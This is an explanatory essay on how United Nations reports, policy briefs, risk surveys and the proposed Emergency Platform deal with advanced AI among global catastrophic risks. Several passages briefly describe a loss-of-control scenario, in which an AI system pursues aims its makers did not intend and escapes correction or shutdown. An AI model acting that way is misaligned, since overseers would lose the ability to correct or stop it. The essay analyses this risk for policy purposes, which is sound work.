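# Advanced AI in the United Nations' plans for global catastrophic risk

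## Which UN documents deal with global catastrophe, and what authority does each have?

The United Nations long dealt with the gravest dangers one at a time. The World Health Organization handled epidemics, the parties to the climate treaties handled warming, and disarmament conferences and the Security Council handled nuclear arms. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted an attempt to prepare for large disasters whatever their cause. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed, among many other reforms, a regular report on global risks, a Declaration on Future Generations, and an Emergency Platform, which would be a set of protocols for convening governments and others when a crisis hits much of the world at once. His office has since published two editions of a UN Global Risk Report. Member states adopted the Declaration in September 2024, but not the Platform in the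 form he wanted.

None of these documents is binding law. Governments negotiated and adopted the Declaration, while the rest are advice from the UN Secretary-General or, in the case of the Global Risk Report, largely a record of survey respondents' opinions. The same statement about artificial intelligence would therefore carry very different weight depending on which document it appeared in.

The UN texts rarely single out advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their near successors. People worry about such systems for several distinct reasons. Misuse means that a person, group or government uses a capable system to do large-scale harm, such as designing a pathogen or attacking hospitals and power grids. Loss of human control means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and nobody manages to correct it or shut it down in time. This can happen without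 a malicious user. Concentration of power means that a company or state that controls the best systems gains so large an economic, military or political advantage that others can no longer hold it in check. A text can deal with one of these dangers and miss the others. For example, rules against AI-designed weapons would do little to prevent a well-meaning developer from losing control of a system.

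### What counts as a global risk

Researchers use *global catastrophic risk* for the risk of an event that would severely harm a large part of humanity. *Existential risk* is narrower and covers human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

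The UN's term, "global risk", has no agreed definition. In the questionnaire for its first survey, the United Nations (2024) told respondents it did not endorse any single definition and asked them to think of an uncertain event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". The first *Global Risk Report* (United Nations, 2024) uses nearly the same wording, with "the planet" in place of "ecosystems".

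That threshold is well below catastrophe. The survey's list of 28 risks includes rising inequality and a widespread debt crisis alongside pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. Of the respondents who gave an answer, 84 per cent thought that misinformation and disinformation were already having an impact of this size. The definition does not distinguish a bad decade from the end of civilisation, so a high ranking does not show that respondents expect a risk to cause mass death.

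The Emergency Platform has its own trigger, the *complex global shock*, which is an event that severely disrupts life for much of the world's population and affects several sectors. The effects of COVID-19, for example, spread from hospitals to schools, trade and public finance.

### What each kind of document can oblige anyone to do

A treaty, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, binds the states that ratify it. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can also take decisions that every member state must carry out. The documents examined here are not binding in either way.

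A *report of the Secretary-General* is advice. Guterres can instruct the UN's staff, the Secretariat, which he heads, but he cannot instruct a government. The chapter of *Our Common Agenda* on adapting the UN is divided accordingly, with one part for the Secretariat and the UN system and the other for member states to consider. Guterres could create a foresight unit on his own authority, and his office did so in 2023. A declaration had to wait for governments because only they can declare what they will do.

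A *policy brief* here is a shorter report of the same standing. Guterres issued a series of them in 2023 to turn his broad 2021 proposals into something diplomats could negotiate over. Two from March 2023 are relevant here, one on future generations and one on the Emergency Platform. The briefs are not binding. They have influence because they give negotiators a starting text, though negotiators can delete anything they dislike.

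A *perception survey* records the opinions of a chosen group of people and does not estimate how probable a disaster is. According to *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, the UN presents its latest survey as a snapshot of perceptions, not a prediction. The UN argues that perceptions are worth surveying because they affect which policies people will support and where institutions put their effort. Representatives of member states supplied 83 of the 1,111 responses that the UN analysed for the first edition, but an official's answers do not commit their government to anything.

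The first Global Risk Report is built around a survey, but it also includes three commitments from the Secretary-General, which he could make because they concerned his own staff. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which described them when the report was released, Guterres undertook to create a task team on misinformation and disinformation immediately, finish standard operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, and publish a second Global Risk Report by December 2026. The second report came out some months before that deadline. None of the three commitments was specifically about AI.

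A *declaration adopted by member states* is a text whose wording governments have negotiated. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopts such texts as resolutions. These are legally recommendations, and states face no penalty for ignoring them. They matter politically because diplomats can quote the text to a government that later takes a different position, and the drafters of later resolutions and treaties often borrow agreed wording. The Assembly can also use a resolution to give the Secretary-General a task, which he is expected to carry out. *Our Common Agenda* began with such a resolution, in which member states asked him for recommendations.

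However, negotiation tends to remove or blur wording that an influential government will not accept. If a negotiated text omits a danger, governments may have overlooked it, or they may have discussed it and failed to agree, and readers cannot tell which from the final wording alone. A gap in a report by the Secretary-General is easier to interpret, because he needed no government's consent to fill it.

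### From the anniversary declaration to the second risk report

| Date | Document | Who issued or adopted it | Agreed by member states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Declaration on the UN's 75th anniversary | General Assembly | Yes |
| August 2021, presented in September | *Our Common Agenda* | Secretary-General | No |
| March 2023 | Policy briefs on future generations and on the Emergency Platform | Secretary-General | No |
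| September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations as annexes | Member states at the Summit of the Future | Yes |
| July 2025 | First Global Risk Report, with survey data from February to May 2024 | Executive Office of the Secretary-General | No |
| 15 September 2026 | Second Global Risk Report | United Nations, with a foreword by the Secretary-General | No |

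The anniversary declaration contained twelve commitments, the last of which was to "be prepared". IISD reported that Guterres presented his response to the declaration at the General Assembly on 10 September 2021, where the Assembly's president, Volkan Bozkir, warned that plans are "mere paper unless they are sufficiently resourced". IISD also reported that the proposed Summit of the Future was tentatively planned for September 2023, but it took place a year later.

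The first Global Risk Report was also late, although the United Nations had told respondents in the questionnaire that it would come out before the Summit. The National University of Singapore, whose risk institute helped run the survey, announced the results in *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025) on 4 July 2025, more than nine months after the Pact was adopted. The negotiators did not have the published findings, so it would be a mistake to read the Pact as the governments' response to the survey.

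The first edition also appeared fourteen months after the last questionnaire, and Guterres acknowledged in the preface that circumstances had changed since the UN collected the data. That delay hardly matters for a slow-moving danger such as biodiversity loss, but AI systems changed a great deal in that time, so the first edition is best read as a record of opinion in the spring of 2024.

The second edition of the UN report came out on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). The UN says the survey covered 1,300 people in 155 countries. The report is easy to confuse with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which has nearly the same title and also draws on a survey of about 1,300 people. The Forum is not part of the UN, and its annual report reached its 21st edition in January 2026.

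### The UN Futures Lab and the authorship of the Global Risk Report

*Strategic foresight* is the structured study of several possible futures, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. A team might imagine the same disaster in a world where governments cooperate closely and in one where they barely speak, then ask which of today's arrangements would still work.

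The UN's hub for this work is the UN Futures Lab, which the Executive Office of the Secretary-General established in 2023 based on a proposal in *Our Common Agenda*. It consists of a small central team called the Global Hub and a wider network of UN bodies and outside partners. According to UNSCEB, the board of UN agency heads, a committee of UN officials decided in March 2023 that the Lab would lead a new community of practice for foresight staff across the UN system, with UNESCO as coordinator.

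A programme document from the UN Futures Lab (2024) sets out how the Lab was to run in 2025. The Executive Office and the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which provides the administrative platform, share control through a steering committee on which they have equal numbers of seats. The Executive Office chairs the committee, and a simple majority decides if members cannot reach consensus. The 2025 budget was about $1.88 million, including $1.55 million for staff. The programme was due to end on 31 December 2025 unless the committee extended it.

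Most of the UN Futures Lab's output helps other people do foresight. Its first large product was the *UN Strategic Foresight Guide* (2023), a practical handbook for UN staff. *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight in Action* (2025), produced with the International Science Council, presents case studies from the Global South. The Lab also supported a 2024 foresight report by the UN Environment Programme and the 2025 global risk assessment by the UN's disaster-reduction office. Its community of practice reached about 2,250 people by the end of 2024. Catastrophe is only a small part of this work. The Lab's examples of trends that the Global Hub helps others plan for include migration, food security, education, peace and security, water, climate change, urban development and inclusion, but not AI.

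The Lab's managers listed in the programme's risk register the possibility that member states would understand the dangers ahead but fail to act, so that the Lab's products would never get beyond research. They rated this risk as possible, with a major impact. They also noted that the Global Hub had no donors at the time, although they were counting on a contribution from Spain.

The United Nations credits the first edition of the Global Risk Report to the Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit of the Executive Office, working under the Under-Secretary-General for Policy. The unit's director was also a contact person for the Lab's programme, which helps explain why people confuse the two. The Lab gave general support and built the four scenarios at the end of the report, which run to 2050 and range from a breakdown of international cooperation to much stronger cooperation. Researchers at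 the University of Denver assessed the candidate risks one by one and supplied modelling for the scenarios. The governments of Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore provided funding.

UN officials and their advisers decided to count AI as a global risk and chose the words for describing it. The report's funding did not make it a statement by governments. More than 20 technical specialists from across the UN system reviewed the shortlist of risks. After consultations that ended in February 2024, the final 28 went to two internal committees of the Secretary-General, which endorsed them.

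## What did Our Common Agenda propose on extreme risks, and where did it place AI?

Five of the 131 numbered paragraphs in *Our Common Agenda* cover the gravest dangers. They form a short section called "Addressing major risks" in the fourth chapter. Most of that chapter concerns global public goods, which are benefits such as peace or the control of disease that no country can secure by itself. Guterres explained risk as a failure to provide these goods, which leaves countries with a global public "bad" instead. On this view, a pandemic is partly a failure to invest in public health, and a nuclear war is partly a failure to keep the peace. AI is harder to describe in these terms. The closest public good in the chapter is the internet, and Guterres put his one proposal about AI alongside it.

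### Acting before anyone agrees on definitions

Guterres referred to "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" without defining them. He thought it worth trying to define and identify them better, but he did not want governments to wait for agreement before acting. He compared this approach to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. He also argued that preparing for such risks costs far less than failing to prepare.

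Guterres did not apply the argument to AI, although it would suit advanced AI well. Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and they may still disagree when it is too late to prepare.

The report does not define "existential" and uses the word for very different dangers. Guterres applied it to nuclear weapons, which he said had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He also called the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine scientific facts "an existential risk to humanity". Disinformation could make other disasters harder to stop, but he did not explain how it might end civilisation or prevent a recovery. His use of the word is therefore a poor guide to how bad he thought a danger could become, though he never applied it to AI.

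Guterres saw several causes of extreme risk growing at once: technological advances, climate change and diseases that pass from animals to people. Since nobody knows which disaster will come next, he wanted new preparedness and response measures to be "agnostic" about the type of crisis. His examples were another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event and a fast-moving environmental disaster. He ended the list with a catch-all for scientific or technological developments that had "gone awry" for lack of effective ethical and regulatory frameworks.

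The UN can reasonably plan its response to a global emergency without knowing the cause, because in any such emergency someone has to bring governments, banks and companies together quickly. But each danger needs its own preventive measures, since disease surveillance, for example, does nothing to stop a nuclear war. Guterres called for stronger legal frameworks, better data and proper funding, and said that many of these elements were in other parts of the report. Those parts contain pages of proposals on pandemics and climate change, but only one sentence on AI.

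### The proposals for foresight and for future generations

Guterres wanted the UN Futures Lab to assess how major policies would affect the future, bring together foresight experts from across the UN system, and report regularly on long-term trends and catastrophic risks. The lab would also help governments build up their own foresight.

The Lab was also meant to support a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, which the UN would present to member states every five years. Its staff would consult outside experts and draw on existing work, such as the International Monetary Fund's annual early warning exercise. Guterres wanted to link the findings to the action needed and, "as appropriate", to arrangements for governing each risk.

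Five years between editions is much too long for AI, though it is reasonable for population change or rising seas. If the UN had published a first edition alongside *Our Common Agenda* in 2021, the next would not have been due until 2026, and chatbots came into wide use between those dates.

Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to respond to disasters, which any sufficiently large crisis would trigger automatically, whatever its cause. He also promised to try to re-establish the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board so that the UN could offer more reliable evidence about risks and opportunities.

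Guterres also made proposals on behalf of people not yet born, who have the most to lose from a permanent catastrophe and no say in today's decisions. He proposed a Special Envoy to represent those expected to be born over the coming century. A Declaration on Future Generations would set out duties to them and create a way to monitor how well governments deal with long-term problems. He also invited states to repurpose the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ of the UN that once supervised territories on their way to self-government and has been inactive since 1994. The Council could represent future generations and advise on managing global risks. Guterres wrote that 10.9 billion people are expected to be born this century, but a chart in the same chapter gives that figure as the projected world population in 2100.

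### Where AI and autonomous weapons appear

Our Common Agenda mentions artificial intelligence by name three times. The first is in the third chapter, on young people and future generations. There Guterres listed AI and gene editing as new technologies that humanity will have to manage over several lifetimes, alongside a warming planet, ageing populations, urbanisation and changes in welfare provision.

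The second mention is in the fourth chapter, under a heading about the "digital commons". Guterres suggested that the Global Digital Compact, then a proposed agreement on principles for an open and secure digital future, could "promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to ensure that it is "aligned with shared global values". The third repeats this idea in a summary table of proposals, under the commitment to improve digital cooperation.

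Guterres was using the word "alignment" more loosely than AI researchers do, who mean getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. His sentence follows a list of issues such as internet access, personal data and misleading content, and nothing near it concerns systems that escape human control.

Our Common Agenda twice mentions lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, both times in connection with peace. Guterres proposed internationally agreed limits on them as part of a new agenda for peace. In the summary table, he grouped them with nuclear weapons and cyberwarfare under "strategic risks", a more serious label than he gave AI as a whole.

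Our Common Agenda discusses pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons in many places, so the table below gives only the main passages. Guterres devoted eight paragraphs to global health, ten to the climate and the environment, and two long ones to threats to peace, including nuclear weapons.

| Danger | Where Guterres named it | How grave he said it was | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Chapter IV, paragraphs 64–71 (global health), and among the extreme risks | Managing health well is essential to the safety of human life | A global COVID-19 vaccination plan, a stronger and better-funded World Health Organization, more money for preparedness |
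| Climate change | Chapter IV, paragraphs 78–87 (the planet), and among the extreme risks | Its effects threaten "our very existence", and some damage could take centuries or longer to reverse | A 1.5°C limit on warming, net zero emissions by 2050, no new coal after 2021, carbon pricing, $100 billion a year for developing countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Chapter IV, paragraphs 88–89 (peace), and among the extreme risks | They gave humanity the power to cause its own extinction | Stronger commitments not to use them and a time frame for eliminating them |
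| Artificial intelligence | Chapter III, paragraph 41 (future generations), and chapter IV, paragraph 93 (digital); not named among the extreme risks | A long-term challenge, with no severity given | Regulation, which the Global Digital Compact could promote |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Chapter IV, paragraph 89 (peace); not named among the extreme risks | A strategic risk | Internationally agreed limits |

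An official could still find some support in the text for counting AI among the extreme risks. Guterres named biological attacks and cyberattacks, which would cover someone using AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A system that escaped its makers' control would fit the catch-all about technology gone awry. Concentration of power is harder to place. In the digital section, Guterres complained that large technology companies had become "geopolitical actors" without responsibilities to match their profits, but he treated this as a problem of accountability and did not suggest that it could lead to catastrophe.

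However, the catch-all could apply equally well to gene editing or to a technology that does not yet exist, and Guterres did not assign anyone a task under it or attach a preventive measure to it.

The Secretary-General's plan for the Summit of the Future also separated AI from major risks. He suggested seven possible tracks for the meeting. The track on digital technology included the Global Digital Compact, and with it AI regulation, while the track on peace and security included autonomous weapons. Major risks and the Emergency Platform had their own track, so diplomats working on major risks would have had little reason to discuss AI.

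### Why AI received so little space

The date is part of the explanation, since the United Nations issued the official text on 5 August 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. By mid-July, health workers had given about 3.4 billion doses of vaccine, and Guterres estimated that the world needed more than 11 billion to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people. He called ending the pandemic the greatest near-term test of international cooperation.

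For Our Common Agenda, the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, and the epidemic-modelling company Metabiota simulated the first year of the pandemic under different levels of cooperation. They estimated that about 5 million people had died. With weaker cooperation and no vaccine in the first twelve months, the toll could have been 10 to 19 million, and with better cooperation, 1.0 to 2.6 million. A similar exercise on climate change estimated that warming of 4.4°C by 2100 would cut global output per person by more than 30 per cent, while warming of 1.5°C would cut it by 8 per cent. These estimates rest on many assumptions, but they let Guterres show governments how much cooperation might help, and the report has no comparable estimates for AI.

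When *Our Common Agenda* was published, general-purpose AI systems were not yet in wide use. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, made up of agency heads, wrote in its *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) that AI governance became much more important from late 2022, as generative AI spread and many leaders voiced concern about existential risk. Guterres gave a similar account in a September 2024 video message, published by the United Nations as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, saying that generative AI had "exploded in popularity" the year before.

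The date cannot be the whole explanation, because people had been writing about existential risk from AI for years, and the drafters had access to at least one such work. *"Our Common Agenda" Report of the Secretary-General: Acknowledgments and selected references* is a separate United Nations list of written contributions and other sources for the report. It includes *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts AI among the dangers. The United Nations cautions that the list is incomplete and that including a work does not mean endorsing it. The list also does not link the book to any passage, so it shows only that the drafters had access to it. The only entry with AI in its title is a contribution by K.-F. Lee called "The AI Economy needs our global collaboration".

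Habit probably mattered too, since the UN had already been discussing AI as a branch of digital policy. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, records that Guterres proposed an expert body on AI in his 2020 road map for digital cooperation but did not set it up until October 2023. He also proposed to build the Global Digital Compact on that road map. This earlier work helps to explain why his staff put AI under digital cooperation in 2021, and the timing helps to explain why they wrote so little about it.

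### What the High-level Advisory Board changed in 2023

In *Our Common Agenda* Guterres also promised to appoint a High-level Advisory Board, led by former heads of state or government, to identify where global governance most needed improving. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the twelve-member Board. Despite its similar name, it had a different task from the expert body on AI. Its report, like *Our Common Agenda*, was only advice. The Board released it on 18 April 2023, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *UN Advisory Board urges global action to tackle crisis* (2023).

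*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), by the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, took up several of the earlier ideas. The board strongly supported an Envoy for Future Generations with a broad mandate to hold international institutions to their commitments. It also proposed a network of public and private organisations that would agree in advance to share data in a crisis, which it thought could strengthen the Emergency Platform.

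The members went much further on AI than Guterres had. They wrote that the unregulated growth of transformative AI posed "massive – even existential – risks". The 2021 report contains no similar judgement. Their warning appears in a chapter on current and emerging risks that also covers the security effects of climate change, pandemics, biological weapons and organised crime. Elsewhere, they asked the Summit of the Future to adopt a definition of collective security that acknowledged the risks of AI.

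The Board criticized existing efforts to govern AI on several grounds. National and regional rules differed widely, and poorer countries had little say in them. International institutions had fallen far behind private companies. States and armed groups could misuse the technology, and people working on development and climate often ignored its effects on security.

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism recommended that governments use the Summit to agree on a timeline for a global system to govern the design, development and use of AI. Governments, companies and civil society would hold a series of talks to produce common definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks. The Scientific Advisory Board could report regularly on changes in the technology, and a fund could encourage research and preparedness on existential risks from ungoverned AI.

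These proposals treated AI more like the other extreme risks, but the Board still wanted to give the work to a digital institution. The talks would take place under a new Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization, which would also deal with human rights online, data governance, internet access, and regular assessments of digital development and its harms. A body with so many duties might treat AI catastrophe as a minor item.

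The Board's plans for older dangers were also more concrete than its plan for AI. For pandemics, it proposed a council of heads of state and an independent monitoring body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. It described nuclear weapons as the "most immediate existential risk to life on this planet". It asked all nuclear states to promise not to use them first and called for a date for abolishing them, suggesting 2045. For AI, governments would start by agreeing when to set up a system, whose form was still undecided.

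The change between the two reports is consistent with the idea that Guterres simply wrote too early. The Board's secretariat began work in January 2022, and the surge of interest in generative AI came before it finished. But the reports also had different authors, and members of an advisory board can be blunter than a Secretary-General who needs the cooperation of 193 governments. David Passarelli and Adam Day of the United Nations University, who helped run the secretariat, had also written *Governing Uncertainty* (2021), which is on the reference list for *Our Common Agenda*, so they were working on global risk before chatbots became popular.

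Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but had not agreed on formal rules. The Board suggested setting a deadline for draft rules, after which the General Assembly would take over. It also asked states to consider a worldwide ban on launching nuclear weapons without human control. Such a ban would address one way AI could help start a nuclear war, and governments could adopt it without waiting for the wider system of AI governance.

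## How was the Emergency Platform meant to work, and did it cover AI?

In General Assembly consultations in early 2022, governments welcomed the idea of an Emergency Platform but asked Guterres what would activate it, who would take part and how the UN would fund it. He answered in his second policy brief, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). Elena Kosolapova of IISD reported that he launched the brief on 9 March 2023. It sets out his recommendations in seventeen points, which he hoped member states would use in the Pact for the Future.

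### What counts as a complex global shock

Guterres defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for "a significant proportion of the global population" and causes further harm in several sectors. A worldwide emergency confined to one sector would not qualify, and an earthquake that levelled one capital city would probably affect too few people. He did not say how large a proportion counts as significant.

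The word "event" also narrows the definition. A slow transfer of power from governments to a few AI companies could do lasting damage without producing an event to respond to.

Guterres wrote that at least two such shocks had already occurred this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022. In the second, problems with food, energy and finance made one another worse. Higher energy prices, for example, make fertiliser more expensive, which raises food prices. He estimated that the crisis affected over a billion people, roughly one in eight, so a shock can qualify while falling far short of a global catastrophe.

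Guterres based his case for the Platform on these two crises. During the pandemic, he argued, the UN and other international bodies failed to persuade governments at the highest level to share vaccines fairly or to give poorer countries enough financial support. He improvised a response to the cost-of-living crisis by convening a Global Crisis Response Group in April 2022, with six heads of state and government as its champions and a steering committee under his deputy. The General Assembly welcomed it the following month. The group was close to a trial run for the Platform. It shows that he could already bring people together without new powers, and that he wanted a procedure agreed in advance.

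Guterres noted that governments had often improved international arrangements after a disaster. They reformed humanitarian aid after the Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, raised the G20 to a meeting of national leaders during the financial crisis of 2008, and agreed to a health emergencies programme at the World Health Organization after the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Advanced AI had caused no comparable disaster by 2023, so none of the lessons that shaped the design came from it.

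### From a crisis to a working platform

Guterres asked member states, through the General Assembly, to give the Secretary-General a "standing authority" in advance to convene an Emergency Platform whenever a large enough shock occurred. Once the Assembly had granted that authority, UN staff would write detailed internal protocols for a range of scenarios.

Guterres kept the word "automatically" from his 2021 proposal, but the procedure he described depends on judgement. No death toll or fall in output would set the Platform going by itself. The Secretary-General would instead weigh four factors:

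- how severe the crisis is, judged for example by the number of people it harms, its effect on the world economy or the damage to the environment;
- how far it reaches, in people, countries and regions;
- how complex it is, and whether it calls for cooperation between sectors and institutions that normally work apart;
- whether an existing mechanism could cope, and whether a platform could usefully add political support.

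"Automatic" therefore meant only that the Secretary-General would not have to ask governments for permission each time. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a Stimson Center study by Peter Hoffman (2024), explained that Guterres avoided numerical thresholds because he thought the data could be misleading. Others wanted fixed thresholds to keep politics out of the decision.

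Before deciding, the Secretary-General would consult the president of the General Assembly and, "as appropriate", the president of the Security Council. He would also consult the national authorities or regional organisations concerned, and the international agencies and financial institutions responsible for the affected sectors. Guterres did not propose giving any of them a veto. However, the decision would have to respect state sovereignty, and each government would keep primary responsibility for people in its territory.

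The Secretary-General would also choose which companies, civil society groups and experts to invite. Those invited would join willing governments, UN agencies, regional bodies and international financial institutions. The Secretary-General could invite an AI developer, but the plan would not require it to attend.

Agencies with relevant expertise would lend staff to support the meetings, using a roster the UN had drawn up and agreements already in place. The staff would form a task team, write a response strategy and supply data and recommendations. Existing budgets would cover the initial costs, and the participants would cover most of the later ones. Guterres wanted the Platform to concentrate on high-level persuasion and leave operations, such as delivering vaccines or food, to the agencies already responsible for them.

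Participants would have to make clear commitments. A government might offer money or technical help, lobby other influential actors, or significantly change its policy. Guterres wanted participants to accept accountability for these commitments, but he proposed no penalty for breaking them. UN agencies and international financial institutions would report to the Secretary-General on their part in the response, while still answering to their own governing bodies.

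A platform would last for a finite period that depended on the type of shock. The Secretary-General could then extend it "for such time as necessary", and Guterres set no maximum length. The Secretary-General would report regularly to the General Assembly but would not need its approval for an extension. In 2021 Guterres had said that the Platform's terms of reference would include criteria for deactivating it, but in 2023 he still offered none. A platform would therefore end when its period ran out and the Secretary-General chose not to renew it.

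### The seven kinds of shock on the list

Guterres listed seven kinds of shock that the world might face in future:

1. large climatic or environmental events that cause major social and economic disruption or environmental damage;
2. pandemics with cascading effects;
3. high-impact events involving a biological agent, whether deliberate or accidental;
4. disruptions to global flows of goods, people or finance;
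5. large-scale destruction or disruption in cyberspace, or a breakdown of digital connections around the world;
6. a major event in outer space that severely disrupts critical systems on Earth;
7. unforeseen events, or "black swans".

The list includes neither AI nor nuclear weapons, and neither appears elsewhere in the main text, in the thirteen endnotes or in the titles of the seven figures. Guterres came closest to mentioning AI when he named "rapid technological advances", alongside climate change and global interconnection, as a reason to expect more frequent shocks.

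Armed conflict is also missing from the list. Guterres wrote that geopolitical competition could make a shock worse and that a shock could threaten peace and security, but he did not discuss war itself as a shock. The war in Ukraine, which contributed to the cost-of-living crisis, appears only in an endnote, in the title of another UN publication. Hoffman thought that even very destructive wars might not qualify because their effects stay within a region. He gave the example of Sudan, where 25 million people needed aid and 11 million had fled their homes without leaving the country.

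In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres called for measures "agnostic" about the type of crisis, and his examples included a new war, a nuclear event and technology that had "gone awry". By 2023 he had dropped these three examples and added disruptions to trade and events in outer space, without explaining why.

Diplomacy may explain why war and nuclear weapons were dropped. Both are matters for the Security Council, whose five permanent members all have nuclear arms and would resent a rival forum under the Secretary-General. Guterres promised that the Platform would not intrude on the Council's role. Diplomacy does not explain the omission of AI well, because the Council had no special claim to that subject.

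Guterres put outer space on the list of shocks even though it had its own brief. That makes it less likely that he left AI off the list because another of his eleven briefs, the one on the Global Digital Compact, covered it.

Timing is a better explanation for the omission of AI. The General Assembly's French edition, the United Nations' *Améliorer la riposte internationale face aux chocs mondiaux complexes* (2023), is dated 15 February, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism did not publish its warning about existential risks from AI until April. Even so, Guterres had imagined a technological disaster in 2021, and in 2023 he left out that broader category too.

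In September 2023 the International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* gave a different list. It included nuclear winter among the technological hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and discussed AI under the heading of "missing and underrepresented drivers of global risks".

### Would an "agnostic" platform have covered AI anyway?

Guterres again wanted the Platform to be "agnostic" about the type of risk, so on one reading he did not need to name AI. His definition covers the effects of an event and does not mention its cause, and neither do the four factors for activation. He introduced the seven shocks as only "some" of those the world might face, and the last item is open-ended. AI could also cause several of the others, for instance if someone used it to design a pathogen or disable payment systems.

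The cost-of-living crisis supports this reading. Guterres used it as one of his two examples of a global shock, even though a war had helped to cause it and war is not on the list. By the same reasoning, an AI system could lead to an emergency platform without being on the list.

The "black swan" category fits AI less well. Guterres took the term from a book by the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for events that lie outside normal expectations. Researchers had been warning of an AI catastrophe for years, so a planner who classed one as unforeseen would be ignoring their warnings.

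The more serious objection is that people tend not to prepare for risks that nobody has named. The Platform's main advantage over an improvised meeting would have been the work done beforehand to build a roster of specialists, reach agreements with agencies and write protocols for different scenarios. The list of seven shocks was the obvious guide for choosing the specialists and scenarios. An official working from it would look for epidemiologists, climate scientists, economists and experts on cybersecurity and satellites, but would have no prompt to recruit people who understand how developers train and monitor AI models, or to find out whom to call at each company in an emergency.

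Borrowing such people at short notice would also have been difficult. In a pandemic the Secretary-General could turn to the World Health Organization for staff, but in March 2023 the UN had no comparable agency for AI, and he had not yet set up his expert body on the subject. Guterres acknowledged that the international response machinery for several potential shocks was "underdeveloped or non-existent", but did not say which shocks he meant.

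In 2021, Guterres suggested regular exercises to test the Platform and find its weaknesses, but the 2023 brief contains no plan for them. A drill based on an AI emergency could have shown officials which experts and companies were missing from their lists.

Hoffman reports that some critics thought no single instrument could deal with every shock, since a financial crisis and a humanitarian disaster need different responses. They argued that the UN should design different platforms for different cases. The London think tank Chatham House has since made a similar argument about AI. It proposes that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. Organisations could activate such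 protocols without waiting for states to agree on a treaty.

If the General Assembly had accepted the proposal, the Secretary-General would have had the authority to convene a platform for an AI disaster that was large and complex enough, because the wording did not limit platforms to particular kinds of crisis. But he would have started almost from nothing, while in a pandemic he could have drawn on an experienced agency and the memory of COVID-19.

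Even with a response prepared in advance, the Platform would deal with the consequences of a shock rather than prevent it. Two of the four factors for convening it, severity and reach, measure harm that is already under way. Waiting for harm to begin is reasonable for a price crisis, which gets worse over months and which governments can ease, but it is of little use against an AI system that its developers can no longer stop or a nuclear war that is over within hours. For prevention, Guterres pointed to the Sustainable Development Goals, the Paris Agreement and the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, none of which is an agreement on AI.

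### What outside commentators asked for

Most of the public argument was about the Secretary-General's power. Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the proposal a "stunning attempted power grab" that would weaken national governments. Peter Hoffman and Richard Ponzio replied for the Stimson Center that participation would be voluntary and that no decision would be legally binding. Their argument was stronger, because Guterres had not asked for the power to give governments orders. They agreed with Schaefer, however, that the procedure for closing a platform needed more thought. Closing it too early could prolong a crisis, and keeping it open too long could take resources from other emergencies.

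Other critics thought the Platform would be too weak or unnecessary. In Hoffman's account, some said that the Secretary-General could already do everything proposed, and others that without new money the Platform would be little more than public relations. Some developing countries wanted those who cause a shock to pay for the response. Hoffman's examples were armed conflict and carbon emissions, but applied to AI, the principle would make developers or their home governments pay. He also reported a concern that companies might take part without clear legal responsibility for their actions, which would matter a lot in an emergency where a few AI companies controlled the systems involved.

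Fairness was another common theme. Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen, also of the Stimson Center, warned in 2023 that wealthy countries' concerns could determine what counts as a "global" shock. Hoffman cited debt and inflation, which can devastate poor countries while doing much less harm to the rich countries where they began. Yusuf and her colleagues favoured sunset clauses, which would set an end date in advance. They opposed an automatic trigger because they thought it would not suit a platform meant for uncertain situations.

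AI barely came up in the debate about the Platform. Yusuf and colleagues mentioned its "unchecked proliferation" in a list of the world's problems, next to pandemics and cyberwarfare, but did not connect it to the Platform. None of the objections Hoffman listed concerned AI, and he and Ponzio did not mention it in their reply to Schaefer.

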